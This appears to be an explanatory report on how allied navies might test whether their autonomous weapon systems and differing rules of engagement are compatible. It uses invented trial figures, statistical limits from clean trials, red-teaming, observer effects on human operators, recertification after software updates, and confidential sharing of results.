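Suppose the allies run 60 simulated trials under their declared rules: 15 with missiles, 15 with drones, 15 with small boats and 15 with a handover of B's uncrewed boat. Eight of the small boats are attackers and seven carry fishermen. The allies then make some changes and run 60 new trials. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Pass mark | Rules as declared | After changes |
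|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles engaged in time | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Drones engaged in time | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Attacking boats engaged in time | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Acts outside a state's rule | None | 4 | 0 |
| Forbidden assistance | None | 6 | 0 |
| Slowest stop across nations | 15 seconds | 41 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Correct predictions by operators | 54 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
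| Logs that show who authorised what | 60 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The missile result in the first round was predictable from the referral time, but the other failures were less obvious. In four handovers, A's operator took over the uncrewed boat, left it in automatic mode, and so used force without the approval A requires. In six of the small-boat trials, the network merged two radar tracks and dropped the label that should have made B wait.

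Before the second round, A's government authorises automatic fire at fast, low missiles inside a set area. Engineers change the system so that merged tracks keep their labels. The uncrewed boat now switches to approval mode whenever its operator changes, and officers on all three ships can send it a stop command directly. But the changes also allow one attacking boat to get through in the second round, because A's officer is busy with another request.

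The organisers can now choose between three verdicts. The approaches would have been *compatible* if the first round had met every pass mark. They are *compatible with changes* if the second round meets every pass mark and the governments put the changes into their real orders. If A's government agreed to the missile exception only for the exercise, the results in the second column do not show how the real coalition would perform. The approaches are *not compatible* if no changes acceptable to the governments would meet every pass mark.

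Two approaches can also be compatible for one task but not another. Without the missile exception, B could still use A's data against drones, but the group would need another way to deal with missiles. It might station B's own radar further forward, or ensure that A's frigate always has interceptors left. Either arrangement would need its own trials.

### How much do sixty clean trials prove?

Violations are still possible after 60 trials without one, just as they were for the drone's software after its clean test on civilian vehicles. If the true violation rate were 5%, all 60 trials would be clean about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), so the coalition can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 5%. After 300 clean trials, that limit falls to about 1%. When every trial is clean, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

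Suppose that over a month at sea, 40 small boats approach in a way that sets off the same clash. If each approach has a 5% chance of leading to a forbidden strike, there will be two such strikes on average. At 1%, there is still about a one in three chance of at least one.

The calculation should also count only the trials in which the violation could have happened. All six cases of forbidden assistance involved small boats, and the second round had only 15 trials with small boats. The absence of violations in those 15 trials shows that the repair had some effect, because at the old rate of six in 15 the chance of that result would be only about one in 2,000. But the true rate could still be as high as 18%, so 15 trials are far too few to show that the problem is gone.

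The same caution applies to measures that allow some failures. Operators correctly predicted the machine's behavior in 57 of 60 trials, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 99%, so their true rate could be below the 90% that the pass mark was meant to ensure. Allies who want firm evidence that the rate is at least 90% need a higher pass mark or more trials.

Repeated runs of one scenario provide less evidence than runs of different scenarios, because whatever makes the first run succeed will probably make the others succeed too. If the same missile comes from the same direction ten times, and the software responds the same way each time, the ten runs provide little more information than one. Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of trials. For *n* runs in groups of *m*, the effective number is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *r* measures how alike the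 results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

Suppose the 60 trials are really six scenarios, each run ten times without a violation:

| Similarity of repeats (*r*) | Effective number of trials | Highest true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | About 5% |
| 0.1 | About 32 | About 9% |
| 0.5 | About 11 | About 24% |
| 1 | 6 | About 39% |

To keep *r* low, the organisers should vary the direction, distance, weather, traffic and crew, ideally by drawing them at random from the conditions likely in the operation. Varying the crews matters as much as varying the missiles, because sixty trials with one watch team mostly show how good that team is. Ten teams doing six trials each would reveal more.

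Test participants are also scarce. Helmer and colleagues think that most military systems will get tens of them at best, while tests of AI usually rely on huge numbers of runs. If each trial with a crew takes ten minutes, 60 trials take ten hours and 300 take 50 hours. A coalition might manage 300 trials of its missile-defence procedure, but probably not 300 of every clash on the list. It could use automated runs of the software to get the larger numbers and reserve the crews for the clashes where a human mistake would do the most harm.

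### Staged events and real war

No exercise can reproduce the fear of a real missile or the tiredness of a crew in its fifth week. An enemy will also do things the organisers did not think of. The violation rate among staged clashes cannot be taken as the rate in daily operations, where clashes may be rarer or come in bunches.

An exercise can give strong evidence that two approaches are incompatible, but only moderate evidence that they are compatible, because its conditions are easier than combat. If a referral takes 90 seconds in a quiet simulator, it is unlikely to take less than 67 in battle. If the network drops a label when nobody is attacking it, it will probably drop labels in war as well.

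A pass is stronger evidence if someone other than the organisers chooses the events. A red team with permission to exploit the rules would look for the side from which B depends on A's radar. Software can also search for weaknesses. The fortiss white paper describes a program that automatically finds conditions in which a car's emergency braking fails, and proposes using it on drones while varying jamming or false navigation signals. Researchers have so far validated it only on cars and ordinary faults. It would suit the naval case well because it could try thousands of combinations of range, speed and timing, and the organisers could give the worst ones to the crews.

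### Operators who know they are being watched

An officer who is being watched may read every screen more carefully than on an ordinary night, or approve actions faster to look decisive. Participants also learn what an exercise is testing. In the driving experiment, the drivers were warned that the automation might cause collisions, and every automated run contained a failure. That was reasonable for comparing two kinds of steering, but it probably made the drivers more alert than on a normal journey.

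Organisers of an allied exercise can hide its clashes among routine events, for example by scattering 60 clashes through 600 contacts over several long watches, so that officers cannot treat every contact as a trick. They can also compare the exercise with logs from ordinary duty. If officers take 25 seconds over an approval in the exercise but eight seconds on ordinary duty, they were more careful than usual in the exercise, and planners should use the eight-second figure.

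When participants know that umpires are watching, the results most at risk are those that depend on how much care they take, such as refusals, predictions and the quality of checks. Being watched does not affect other results, such as the speed of a radio link or whether a label is missing.

### Software that changes every week

The result applies only to the versions that the allies tested. A retrained model may misclassify different boats as attackers, and a new screen may confuse officers who understood the old one. According to the fortiss white paper, a force that recertifies everything from scratch after each patch cannot keep up with weekly updates.

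Recording exactly what passed the exercise would help. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each autonomous system with the state of its model, and tying the legal weapons review to that state. An exercise result could identify systems the same way and include an expiry date. If B's destroyer then arrives with a model that is not in the record, the allies know at once that the earlier result may not apply.

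They can then repeat only what the change could have affected:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| One state's rules of engagement | The search for clashes, then the events it affects |
| The target-recognition model | Recognition tests, small-boat events and operators' predictions |
| The network software | Tests of labels, handovers and stop commands |
| A ship, replaced by one from another state | The search for clashes and live checks of the links |
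| The crew | Predictions and approval times |

Much of the exercise can run without people. At two minutes each, 300 automated trials take ten hours on one computer, so the coalition could run them overnight after an update. If the update fails the trials, the ships can keep the old version or remove the affected weapon from the shared network until engineers fix the problem.

Boardman and McNeish agree that a retrained model or a new setting calls for reassessment. They acknowledge that doing this quickly during an operation will be challenging, but think it necessary if people are to stay in control. They are also concerned about changes in the environment and the command structure during an operation. Checking the software version would not reveal these changes, so someone on the staff needs to be responsible for noticing when the operation no longer matches the one the allies tested.

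### Results that allies cannot share

The most useful results are as sensitive as the rules themselves. Even allies may not want one another to see how often their models fail. A live exercise adds the risk that outsiders will observe it, for example from a fishing boat.

The allies can keep the clashes in the simulator and use the live trials to test radios and timing with harmless events. A small umpire team, with a cleared officer from each state, could see the full results and give everyone else a pass or fail for each event. That would be enough for a commander assigning ships to threats, but an engineer trying to find out why a label disappeared would need more detail, so the state that owns the software would have to give the umpires more information.

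Hepworth, an Australian officer who took part in the session that Helmer and colleagues recorded, sees sharing performance data as a way to build confidence between militaries. Harjani, a researcher from Singapore at the same session, was more wary and thought complete interoperability unrealistic. Arguments about a testing standard can turn into arguments about who wrote it. Agreeing on the pass marks for one operation is a smaller task than agreeing on a standard for all operations, and it leaves less room for political disputes.

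Some states will still refuse to disclose a result that their partners need. The umpires should then record the event as untested, and the commander should plan as if it had failed. In the naval case, if B will not show how its weapon treats fishing boats, A can still let B use A's radar against missiles but withhold the tracks of ships and boats.
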